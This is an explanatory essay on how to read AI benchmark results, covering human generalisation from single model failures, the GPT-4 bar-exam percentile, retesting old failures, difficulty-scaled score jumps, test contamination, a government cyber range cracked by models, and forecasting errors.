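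Professional work is harder still, because it matters which tasks the model gets wrong and whether the user can predict them. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average but difficult to use if its reliability varies between tasks in ways that are hard to infer. Suppose an adviser has 100 tasks that each take an hour to do by hand and ten minutes to check. One model gets 10% of them wrong, all of a single known type, so the adviser does those ten by hand, which takes 10 hours. A better model gets only 5% wrong, but the errors could be in any of the tasks, so the adviser has to check all 100 and redo five, which takes nearly 22 hours. Both models save a lot of time, but the less accurate one saves more.

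A single failure is also hard to interpret, because a model may have a capacity that it didn't show on that occasion. Cognitive scientists call the underlying capacity competence and the way it shows itself on one occasion performance. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs. It warns against reading human-like qualities into language models' output too easily, and also against the opposite error of dismissing a capacity because the model doesn't show it in a recognisably human way. Experiments have found that people make both errors.

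### How people generalise from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the "human generalization function", their term for how people use a model's success or failure on one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They asked people on the survey site Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them a model's answer to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They collected 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements, 15 per person, on questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks.

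When the team paired questions at random, most pairs did not change people's expectations. A right answer about a television sitcom, for example, gives people no reason to expect a right answer in arithmetic. The team then focused the survey on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds, and trained a small language model on the results to predict when people would change them. The model predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. So a published failure probably shifts more readers' expectations than a published success.

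Vafa and colleagues also explain how a more capable model can do worse in use. Two hypothetical models can both do all arithmetic. One can do nothing else, and its users soon notice and ask it only arithmetic. The other can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its users see it succeed at the harder kind and trust it with both. If they ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets 67% right, while the weaker model gets 100%.

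To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the predicted expectations with the actual answers of eight models. The expectations fitted GPT-4 best for a user willing to rely on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, and worst for a user who demands 99%. But the models differ very little at 99%, where all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392. At that threshold, the measure depends almost entirely on how confident people would be about the questions a model gets wrong, and the scores correspond to an average confidence of a little over 60% for every model. This is good evidence that people would have been too confident about all eight models' mistakes, but the ranking could easily be noise, since it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

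Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested a more specific idea, that people expect problems that are hard for people to be hard for an AI too. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT got 82%, and ChatGPT's success had no relation to how difficult people found a problem. The researchers then paid new participants for accurate predictions. Of these participants, 222 predicted how a randomly chosen person had done and 911 predicted how ChatGPT had done.

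On average, participants expected ChatGPT to get 80% of the problems right, which was very close to its actual score. But they overrated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underrated it on the hardest, where they expected 65%. Its actual score hardly varied with difficulty.

Next, participants saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and revised their prediction for another. Based on the slopes Dreyfuss and Raux report, a success on one of the hardest problems raised expectations by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Both reactions would make sense for a human student, but the difficulty of the problem ChatGPT had answered did not help predict how it would do on another.

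In a further experiment, 117 participants repeatedly gave problems to either a person or an AI and saw the results. People did better than the AI on the easy set (78% to 66%), and the AI did better on the hard set (66% to 23%). When the AI had a name and typed out its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented it as a black box. On an even mix of easy and hard problems, using the AI for everything would give 66% right answers, while giving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would give 72%.

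They also ran a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, which is closer to what happens when a screenshot of an odd mistake spreads. About 900 current or expecting parents saw real answers that had missed the question, though most of the chatbot's answers were very useful. Other parents had rated the answers shown as equally useless, but some of these answers reflected a misunderstanding a person might have, and others did not. Of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones.

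A newer experiment only partly supports this. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The attempts included one, three or five errors, all on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents with one error to 24 with three and 21 with five. The average bid was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

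One likely reason is that participants saw ten results, in order of difficulty, plus a summary of how many had failed. The pattern was easy to see, and someone who knows the failure rate has less need to guess it from a single striking mistake. Anthis and colleagues similarly suggest that people may not mind a tool with weaknesses unlike a human's if those weaknesses are clear. But their data don't rule out a modest effect. An easy error could still count against the tool as much as two extra errors did. Either way, a newspaper should print the number of failures next to the funny example.

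How far an impression spreads also seems to depend on the setting. In Vafa and colleagues' survey, for most pairs of unrelated questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. But *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people who use one system for several tasks carry their early impressions from one task to another. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together even after seeing evidence that they don't. A survey about unnamed models gives people little reason to form an overall opinion, whereas a headline about "AI" encourages people to form one.

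### Bowman's case against underclaiming

Bowman (2021) argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often make current systems look weaker than they are, mainly by reporting an old model's failure without naming the model.

His main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who automatically added text to reading-comprehension questions that fooled models but not people. The best model they studied dropped from 81 points to 39 on one version of the altered questions. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same version, but later papers still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

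The problem was wider than one experiment. Bowman sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference, and none had studied a model released after the summer of 2019. Half had studied only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a newer model of similar design scored 96%. Readers of this literature would therefore compare new models' successes with old models' failures, and might wrongly doubt the successes. Bowman makes the same complaint about scores on adversarially filtered tests, and adds that one could also build such a test against a careful human, who would then score 0%.

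Bowman thinks underrating models does practical harm. A company that can see a system working has little reason to believe a researcher who says it doesn't understand language, and may then ignore the same researcher's accurate warning about bias. Stressing a system's limits therefore may not prevent the biased or dangerous uses that some researchers may hope to discourage. Underrating models also leaves society less prepared for what later ones can do. Bowman calls hype just as real and harmful, and cites a 2018 claim from his own field that machine translation had matched people.

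His evidence shows that papers made misleading claims, but not how much readers believed them. The experiments on generalisation help here, since people seem to change their minds more often after a failure and to give extra weight to failures at easy tasks, which are the kind critics like to publish. But readers can also be too impressed. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, 43% of the predictions about ChatGPT put its chance of being right at 100%, and the best-known exam result of 2023 gave readers good reason to be impressed.

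### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, scoring around the top 10% of test takers. Legal academics and the legal technology company Casetext had run the test. Stanford Law School's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) reports that Casetext and a Stanford centre called the result "a watershed moment".

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, has a multiple-choice half and a written half, each marked out of 200. GPT-4's reported scores were 158 and 140, for a total of 298. The body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, so the claim about the top 10% had to come from another source. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find it in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024). OpenAI gave no source, and the team that ran the test mentioned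 the percentile only in a footnote, which referred to a chart from "a recent exam administration".

The chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam fits, since it places a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. Martínez calculated where the same score would fall in other groups.

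| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The abstract gives the 48th percentile instead of the 45th for the whole exam among those who passed. The figures for the last two groups are also rough because they depend on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected his conclusion.

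Martínez got the same multiple-choice score when he repeated that half, but he questioned how the team had graded the written half. Even so, GPT-4 very probably passed. It would have met even Arizona's high pass mark of 273 if its written score had been 25 points too high. The 90th percentile came from a real comparison with a group made up largely of people who had failed before, but it was reported as a comparison with candidates in general. This is the human baseline problem again, and here it raised GPT-4's result by more than 20 percentile points.

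Martínez worried that inflated estimates would lead lawyers, and people representing themselves, to rely on AI when they shouldn't. He also doubted that even a correct percentile would be a good measure of how well a model does legal work. The exam covers general law rather than the law of any one state, its multiple-choice questions don't resemble what lawyers do, and a model trained on so much legal text is in effect taking a closed-book exam with reference materials. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but these doubts about the exam apply to its successors too.

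### Whether a human exam can measure a machine

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make this objection more generally in the University of Sydney article on Humanity's Last Exam. They argue that a bar exam works for people because the understanding a student needs to pass carries over to the job, but that "for AI it measures only performance on the test itself". In their view, a language model's high score shows that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, but not that it can counsel a nervous client or use judgement in an unclear case.

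*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a few exam questions can test a person's grasp of a concept because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, which good questions catch. A model that misunderstands the concept in some other way can answer all of them correctly. The exam is therefore valid for models only if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. The paper reports many cases where models misunderstand them in different ways, even models with high benchmark scores.

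This is a strong argument against treating an exam pass as a licence to practise. But the word "only" in the Sydney objection is too strong. If a test measured only itself, a model's score on it would not help predict its scores on other tests. Epoch AI compared how 15 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two in mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. Epoch AI combines scores into its Epoch Capabilities Index because of this agreement.

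The correlation is less informative than it looks, though, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, as Epoch AI itself points out. Suppose two benchmarks cover the same five old models and five new ones, every new model beats every old one, and the two rankings are unrelated within each generation. The expected rank correlation is still 0.76. So a figure like 0.73 is good evidence of broad progress, but it may not help anyone choose between two models released in the same month. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five models in common.

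The result also doesn't explain why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that a single dimension captures about half the variation in scores. One underlying ability may improve everything, or developers may be working separately on each skill that customers want, and both would look much the same in the data. A second, weaker dimension separates Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at working through computer tasks but less good at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that developers work on each skill separately.

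The difference matters for predicting how well a model will do a job. If there is one deep ability, a model that improves on the benchmarks should also improve at work nobody has tested. If developers improve each skill separately, it may not, and Riemer and Peter's complaint that companies are cramming for the exam would be a strong one.

Other analyses don't settle the question. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that on four benchmarks the main dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 to early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The later figure comes from just four models, so it is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised. The *ADELE technical blog* reports that researchers have found one, two or three underlying abilities, and attributes the differences to changing groups of models and benchmark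 collections that are too narrow.

These correlations are between tests, so claims about performance at work need separate evidence. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that looked similar. GPT-6 Astra leads or nearly leads many benchmarks, but it wrote no paper that met all the scientists' conditions in the trial of follow-up research described above. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that strong benchmark results may lead practitioners to expect the same gains on a much wider range of untested tasks.

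A profession could test directly whether a model's exam score predicts how well it does real work. It could take, say, ten models released within the same few months, give each of them the exam and 50 pieces of real work with the clients' names removed, and have practitioners mark the work blind. If the exam ranked the models much as the practitioners did, it would be a useful, cheap substitute for their marking, whether or not the models understand anything. Riemer and Peter suggest a smaller version of this when they advise users to build tests from the tasks they need done.

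### Two headlines rewritten

The University of Sydney's headline was "AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'". The exam has no pass mark, so there is nothing to fail. The article itself, from January 2026, reports that the best score had risen to 38.3%. Given how the organisers filtered the questions, a more accurate headline would be:

> Best AI model gets 38% on expert exam built from questions that earlier models failed

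This statement is less exciting, and it makes no claim about intelligence or people. It would need a date, because scores on this exam were rising quickly.

In 2023, the ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* erred in the other direction. "Aces" is generous for a model whose written half was, on Martínez's later estimate, slightly below the middle of the July candidates. The journal couldn't have known that, but it did have the score, 297 by its account, and Arizona's pass mark. It could have written:

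> GPT-4 passes simulated bar exam, 24 points above Arizona's pass mark

With Martínez's figures, a later editor could add a comparison with people:

> GPT-4 passes simulated bar exam with estimated score above two-thirds of July candidates

Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* used the same estimate in a headline stressing that GPT-4 hadn't even broken the 70th percentile. The headline is accurate, but someone who read only that might not realise the model had passed.

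## Repeating the test to measure the pace of gains

A newspaper that has dated its headline can repeat the test later. If the questions, working conditions and marking stay the same, the change in score shows how much the models have improved. People have repeated tests with six questions and tests with thousands, but usually something besides the model changed too.

### Old failures, new models

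Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, listed six mistakes by GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist known for criticising such models. In one example, someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

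The six came from a much longer record. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published the results of 157 tests. These used 83 examples, most of them run at two randomness settings. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, count 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, a success rate of 45%. Marcus and Davis had also filtered this larger set. They wrote the examples to be difficult, tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it handled reasonably. They disclosed that they kept no record of the dropped examples.

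In *My Bet* (June 2022), Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 the six prompts and nine others that GPT-2 had failed in an earlier article by Marcus. The forum post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) repeated the test with GPT-4.

| Prompts | Original model | Newer GPT-3, 2022 | GPT-4, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from January 2020 | GPT-2: 0 | 5 to 7 | 9 |
| Six from August 2020 | GPT-3: 0 | 4.5 | 6 |

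Marcus and Davis had picked prompts that the original models failed, so those models score zero here, and regression to the mean would account for some of the improvement. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus quotes Davis on a further problem. Alexander had tested only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could not have detected backsliding.

Rerunning only the failed tests can greatly exaggerate a model's gains. Suppose a new version succeeds on half of the 86 failed or flawed tests in the record of 157, but no longer succeeds on a third of the other 71. Its success rate rises from 45% to 57%, with 43 + 47 = 90 successes. Someone who reran only the old failures would report a rise from 0% to 50%. When Davis tried the full set of questions on the newer version, he found fewer wacky answers and some corrected mistakes, but also some backsliding. Marcus called the overall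 difference "far more modest than one might have expected".

Some people suspected that OpenAI had repaired the famous examples by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) describes a retest of a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. GPT-3 had once given bizarre explanations for the correlation, but on the retest it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for it. The identical answers could have come from hand repairs or from a setting with little randomness. Alexander checked for hand repairs by trying a similar example alongside each prompt, and he found no sign of them. A commenter on the GPT-4 post reworded a couple of the prompts and got equally good answers. Another pointed out that the web pages about these failures contain GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model trained on them would not obviously have learned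 the right ones.

Marcus accepted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, but he said the models were still very easy to break in whole kinds of reasoning, such as physical and social. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he expected them to succeed.

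The bet would not have measured progress, because two experienced critics can find plenty of failures in a day whether a model fails half the time or one time in 50. Marcus mentioned a more useful number when he wrote that he and Davis might find "fewer absolute howlers per attempt". By counting their attempts, they could have shown how often a model failed rather than only that it could fail, and they could have repeated the count with every new model.

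Alexander also put the questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. With only 15 questions, that is 11 against nine and a half, which is close to a draw, and one child is a weak human baseline. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning, and suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible standard. That forecast looks close to coming true. On single attempts at the easy questions of Humanity's First Exam, the best models already did better than the human raters. But most models still got the car wash question wrong in early 2026, so Marcus was also right that people would keep finding embarrassing errors.

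### Two exams retaken in 2023

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, repeated a whole exam instead of a list of failures. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT a labour economics midterm that his students had taken the previous autumn. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. He then bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. In March 2023, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73, an A. Caplan lost the bet years before its deadline.

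The Bavarian public broadcaster BR had a similar experience with the Abitur, the German school-leaving exam. ChatGPT failed BR's first trial in February 2023. In May, running GPT-4, it passed with a 2, the second-best grade.

Repeating a whole exam reveals any questions that the older model got right and the newer one gets wrong, as well as the failures that were fixed, and both trials used a scale that people already understood. However, both compare GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with GPT-4, so they measure the same step twice and aren't independent measurements of the pace of AI progress. The gap of two or three months between the trials is also misleading, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before Caplan gave the first one.

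The results of a small repeated test should include the number of answers that changed in each direction. Suppose a model gets 15 of 30 questions right and its successor gets 21, with nine questions newly right and three newly wrong. If the two models were equally good, a split at least as lopsided as nine to three would still happen about 15% of the time, so this gain of six is suggestive at best. Rerunning the old model on the same day, if the company still offers it, also helps show how much of the change comes from luck, wording or a new marker.

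### Three steep series

Larger benchmarks suffer less from chance. Scores on three hard ones have risen very quickly:

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.0% (o1, early 2025) | 61.4% (Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026) | About 20 months | Full set, then text-only questions |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months | 50 original problems, then 43 in a corrected version |
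| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under 6 months | None |

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had the best score on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) as of 12 February 2026, at 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). The article gives o1's launch score as 8.3%, but reports can differ even on the first score in a series. It also says human experts score around 90% in their own fields, although the exam's makers never tested any experts.

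The switch to text-only questions explains little of the rise. About 14% of the exam's questions include an image, so a model that got 61.4% of the text questions right and failed every image question would still score about 53% on the full set.

ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%. Epoch AI's corrections affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving about 9% of the sound ones. So the corrections can't explain a rise to 97.6% either.

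Published scores can also change later. TNW reports that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five altered figures. The FrontierMath score for a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, had changed from 87.8% to 78%. Anyone building a series of scores from launch posts should therefore save each page and note the date.

Scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, the older set of visual puzzles. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on a private set at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. A year later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at $0.50 per puzzle, according to figures quoted by thezvi, though the competition had its own rules and questions.

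### How steady progress can produce a jump

A steep rise in a score doesn't have to mean that the models suddenly started to improve faster. Suppose every model has an ability θ, every question has a difficulty b, and the model's chance of a right answer is

1 / (1 + exp(b − θ)).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance is about 5% if its ability is three units below the difficulty, and about 95% if it is three units above. Psychologists use this kind of formula to score people's exams.

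If all the questions are equally hard, the score follows this curve exactly. Solving for θ gives θ − b = ln(s / (1 − s)), where s is the score. This difference is −2.94 at 5% and +2.94 at 95%, so ability has to rise by about 5.9 units between those two scores.

If difficulty is spread evenly over 12 units instead, from −6 to 6, the score is the average of the curve over that range:

(1/12) × [ln(1 + exp(θ + 6)) − ln(1 + exp(θ − 6))].

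The score on the test with a wide spread of difficulty reaches 5% at θ ≈ −6.2 and 95% at θ ≈ 6.2, a span of about 12.4 units. If ability grows by six units a year, the score rises from 5% to 95% in about one year on the test with equally hard questions and in about two years on the test with a wide spread.

| Months after reaching 5% | All questions equally hard | Difficulty spread over 12 units |
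|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 19% | 13% |
| 6 | 51% | 24% |
| 9 | 83% | 36% |
| 12 | 96% | 48% |
| 18 | Over 99% | 73% |
| 24 | Over 99% | 93% |

Six months before the start of this table, both scores would have been about 0.3%, and an observer would have seen hardly any progress on either test, even though ability was growing at the same steady pace throughout.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how different a series can look on this scale. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, gives the three lowest scores in the table below and calls the 7.8% both "scandalously bad and scandalously good". The last column is calculated as if all the games were equally hard.

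| Model | Score, standard harness | Rise in points | Rise in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 22.4 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 32.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 7.6 | 0.3 |

The big gains in percentage points came with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. When measured in units of ability, the first four steps are about the same size, and the largest is from 1.5% to 7.8%. This comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on how few actions a model needs as well as on whether it finishes, the standard harness may handicap some companies' models more than others, and the releases were not evenly spaced.

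The scale also shows why "20 times better" is a poor way to describe progress near zero. Alberto used that phrase for the step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, a rise of about 3.0 units. The same rise would take a model from 50% to 95%, which is less than double the score. Filtered tests such as HLE make this mistake easy because their design puts the first scores close to zero.

Differences in spread may also partly explain why HLE rose more slowly than FrontierMath. If all the questions within each test were equally hard, HLE's rise would equal 2.9 units, or 1.7 a year, and FrontierMath's would equal 6.6 units, or 5.7 a year. But HLE covers dozens of subjects, so its questions probably vary much more in difficulty. With a spread of 12 units, its rise would equal 6.9 units, or about 4.1 a year, which is much closer to FrontierMath's 5.7.

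The 12 units are an assumption, and choosing the spread afterwards can make many histories look steady. Question-by-question results would be a better guide. In the Stanford database of results on the exam by Phan and colleagues, some questions were solved by no system, some by 44% or 78% of systems, and some by all of them, which fits a wide spread. However, only 39% of the results are filled in, so each question has about seven answers on average, and many of the extreme values could be due to chance.

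### A steadier measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to many benchmarks at once. It estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, so a model's index value depends mostly on the benchmarks where scores are still changing.

Epoch AI put GPT-5 at 150 on its index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. It estimates the trend since 2024 at 14 to 15 points a year. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in almost exactly the same period, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 covered most of the scale in half a year. The index had no comparable jump. In November, thezvi reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had only matched Anthropic's Claude Fable on the index.

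The index can show a change of pace. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The steady pace since then is therefore decent evidence that the jumps on individual benchmarks came mainly from where their questions fall on the scale, rather than from a sudden general acceleration.

The index's points have no natural meaning, though. A 15-point gain may make models slightly more useful one year and much more useful the next, depending on which jobs become possible. Keeping up the same yearly gain may also take far more computing power each time. And the index can only combine existing benchmarks, many of which AI companies try hard to do well on.

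### Contamination and ceilings

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. This contamination raises scores when the test is repeated, even if the models have not become better at the subject. It gets worse as a test becomes famous, because people discuss the questions, post solutions and write articles about the models' mistakes.

To help detect whether a model has trained on the published questions, the tester keeps a set of similar questions private and compares each model's scores on the two sets. A gap alone proves little, since the private questions may be harder, so the tester also checks whether the gap grows for models trained after publication.

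Suppose an older model scores 40% on 2,500 public questions and 38% on 500 private ones, and a newer one scores 70% and 55%. The gap between public and private scores has grown from two points to 15. Chance would rarely move the newer model's gap by more than about five points, so contamination or training aimed at the public questions is a likely explanation. The newer model has still improved, but the rise from 38% to 55% on the private questions is the better measure of its gain.

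Private question sets also become less useful with repeated testing. To test a commercial model, testers usually have to send the questions to the company's computers, which is why ARC Prize calls its main set "semi-private". A tester who reports failures to the company in detail, as NPR did with its propaganda questions, immediately makes those questions unfit for repeat tests.

Comparing a score on a public set with one on a private set can mislead even without contamination. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's preferred settings, beat Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3 by 38.3% to 30.2%, but Sol's score was for the public games and Opus 5's was for the semi-private ones. The public games may well be easier, since Sol had scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the semi-private ones in the official harness.

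A test stops measuring progress when scores reach the top of its range. A model that follows GPT-6 Astra can gain at most 2.4 points on FrontierMath Tier 4, however much better it is, and errors in the answer key can make the possible gain even smaller. Models may therefore still be improving when scores stay flat near 100%, as they may be when scores stay flat near zero. Testers usually respond by building a harder test, on which scores start near zero again. Someone who follows only the newest and hardest test will repeatedly see scores rise from near zero to near 100%.

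### A hacking test that fell at first use

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a test set in a simulated company network with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack it. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI announced on 1 December that the test was cracked the first time the institute used it.

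In the task described by Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the model began on a computer with access to the network but no login details for the network's systems. It had to recover the scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the company's research department without being told how.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
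| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every run | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The "five hours" in Engadget's headline was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run out of 12, and a typical run took almost three times as long.

The caveats are substantial. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection but no human or AI defenders, and AISI had disabled one of the usual Windows security features for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the model reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones, which made the test easier than its designers intended. However, AISI thought a bigger budget or a better harness might have improved the results. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against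 taking it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

Zero Energy has only one task, so it is the extreme case of a test whose questions are all equally hard. A single task can go from never solved to always solved between one model and the next, even if ability rises smoothly. Once models succeed every time, time and cost are more informative measures of pace. Both fell by more than 60% between the two Astra models.

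AISI's other measurements suggest that progress in this field has sped up. It tracks the length of hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and that two later models did much better than that trend. The February estimate means that the length multiplies by 5.9 in a year, rather than 2.8.

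At the faster rate, the length of tasks models could handle would have slightly more than doubled during the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A test designed to be just beyond models' abilities when work begins may be within them by the time it is ready. Earlier in the year, AISI had concluded from another simulated network that Claude Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but cautioned that its simulations lacked security features found in real networks. Zero Energy added many of those features, and models overcame them within months.

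### What forecasters expected

Like AISI, others expected tests to last longer than they did. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters about AI, compared predictions with recent benchmark results and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people to solve its games, even when they succeeded. It found that GPT-6 Astra, at max effort in the adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

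The difficulty model suggests one reason for such errors. On the test with equally hard questions, the score would rise from 0.3% to 5% in six months, then by another 46 points in the next six. A forecaster who had seen only the first rise might expect the second to be about five points. Plotting ln(s / (1 − s)) instead of the score s avoids this error, at least when the questions are similar in difficulty.

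Forecasts have also overestimated the pace of gains. "Humanity's Last Exam" said in early 2025 that models could plausibly pass 50% on HLE by the end of that year. The record was still slightly below 50% in February 2026. Alberto wrote in the summer of 2026 that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. That happened in September with the adapter harness, but the best standard score in November was 70.3%. Forecasters should therefore specify the test version and working conditions by which their forecasts will be judged.

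These stories are also a biased sample, because forecasts that prove far too low make news more often than accurate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's comparison is more useful than any single embarrassing prediction because it uses many people's forecasts, recorded in advance.

### The case for slower progress

Sceptics argue that steep benchmark curves exaggerate how fast AI models are improving at work people care about. One model's gains over another on different tests give this some support. OpenAI reports the scores on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and ASCII.jp reports the scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software development among other things.

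| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Rise in ability, equally hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 3.0 |

OpenAI's progress looks enormous on ARC-AGI-3 but modest on OSWorld. A wide spread of difficulty among OSWorld's tasks doesn't fully explain the difference. Even if the tasks were spread over 12 units, the gain would be less than one unit, so progress does seem to have been uneven. But the OSWorld score leaves out the gain in speed. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

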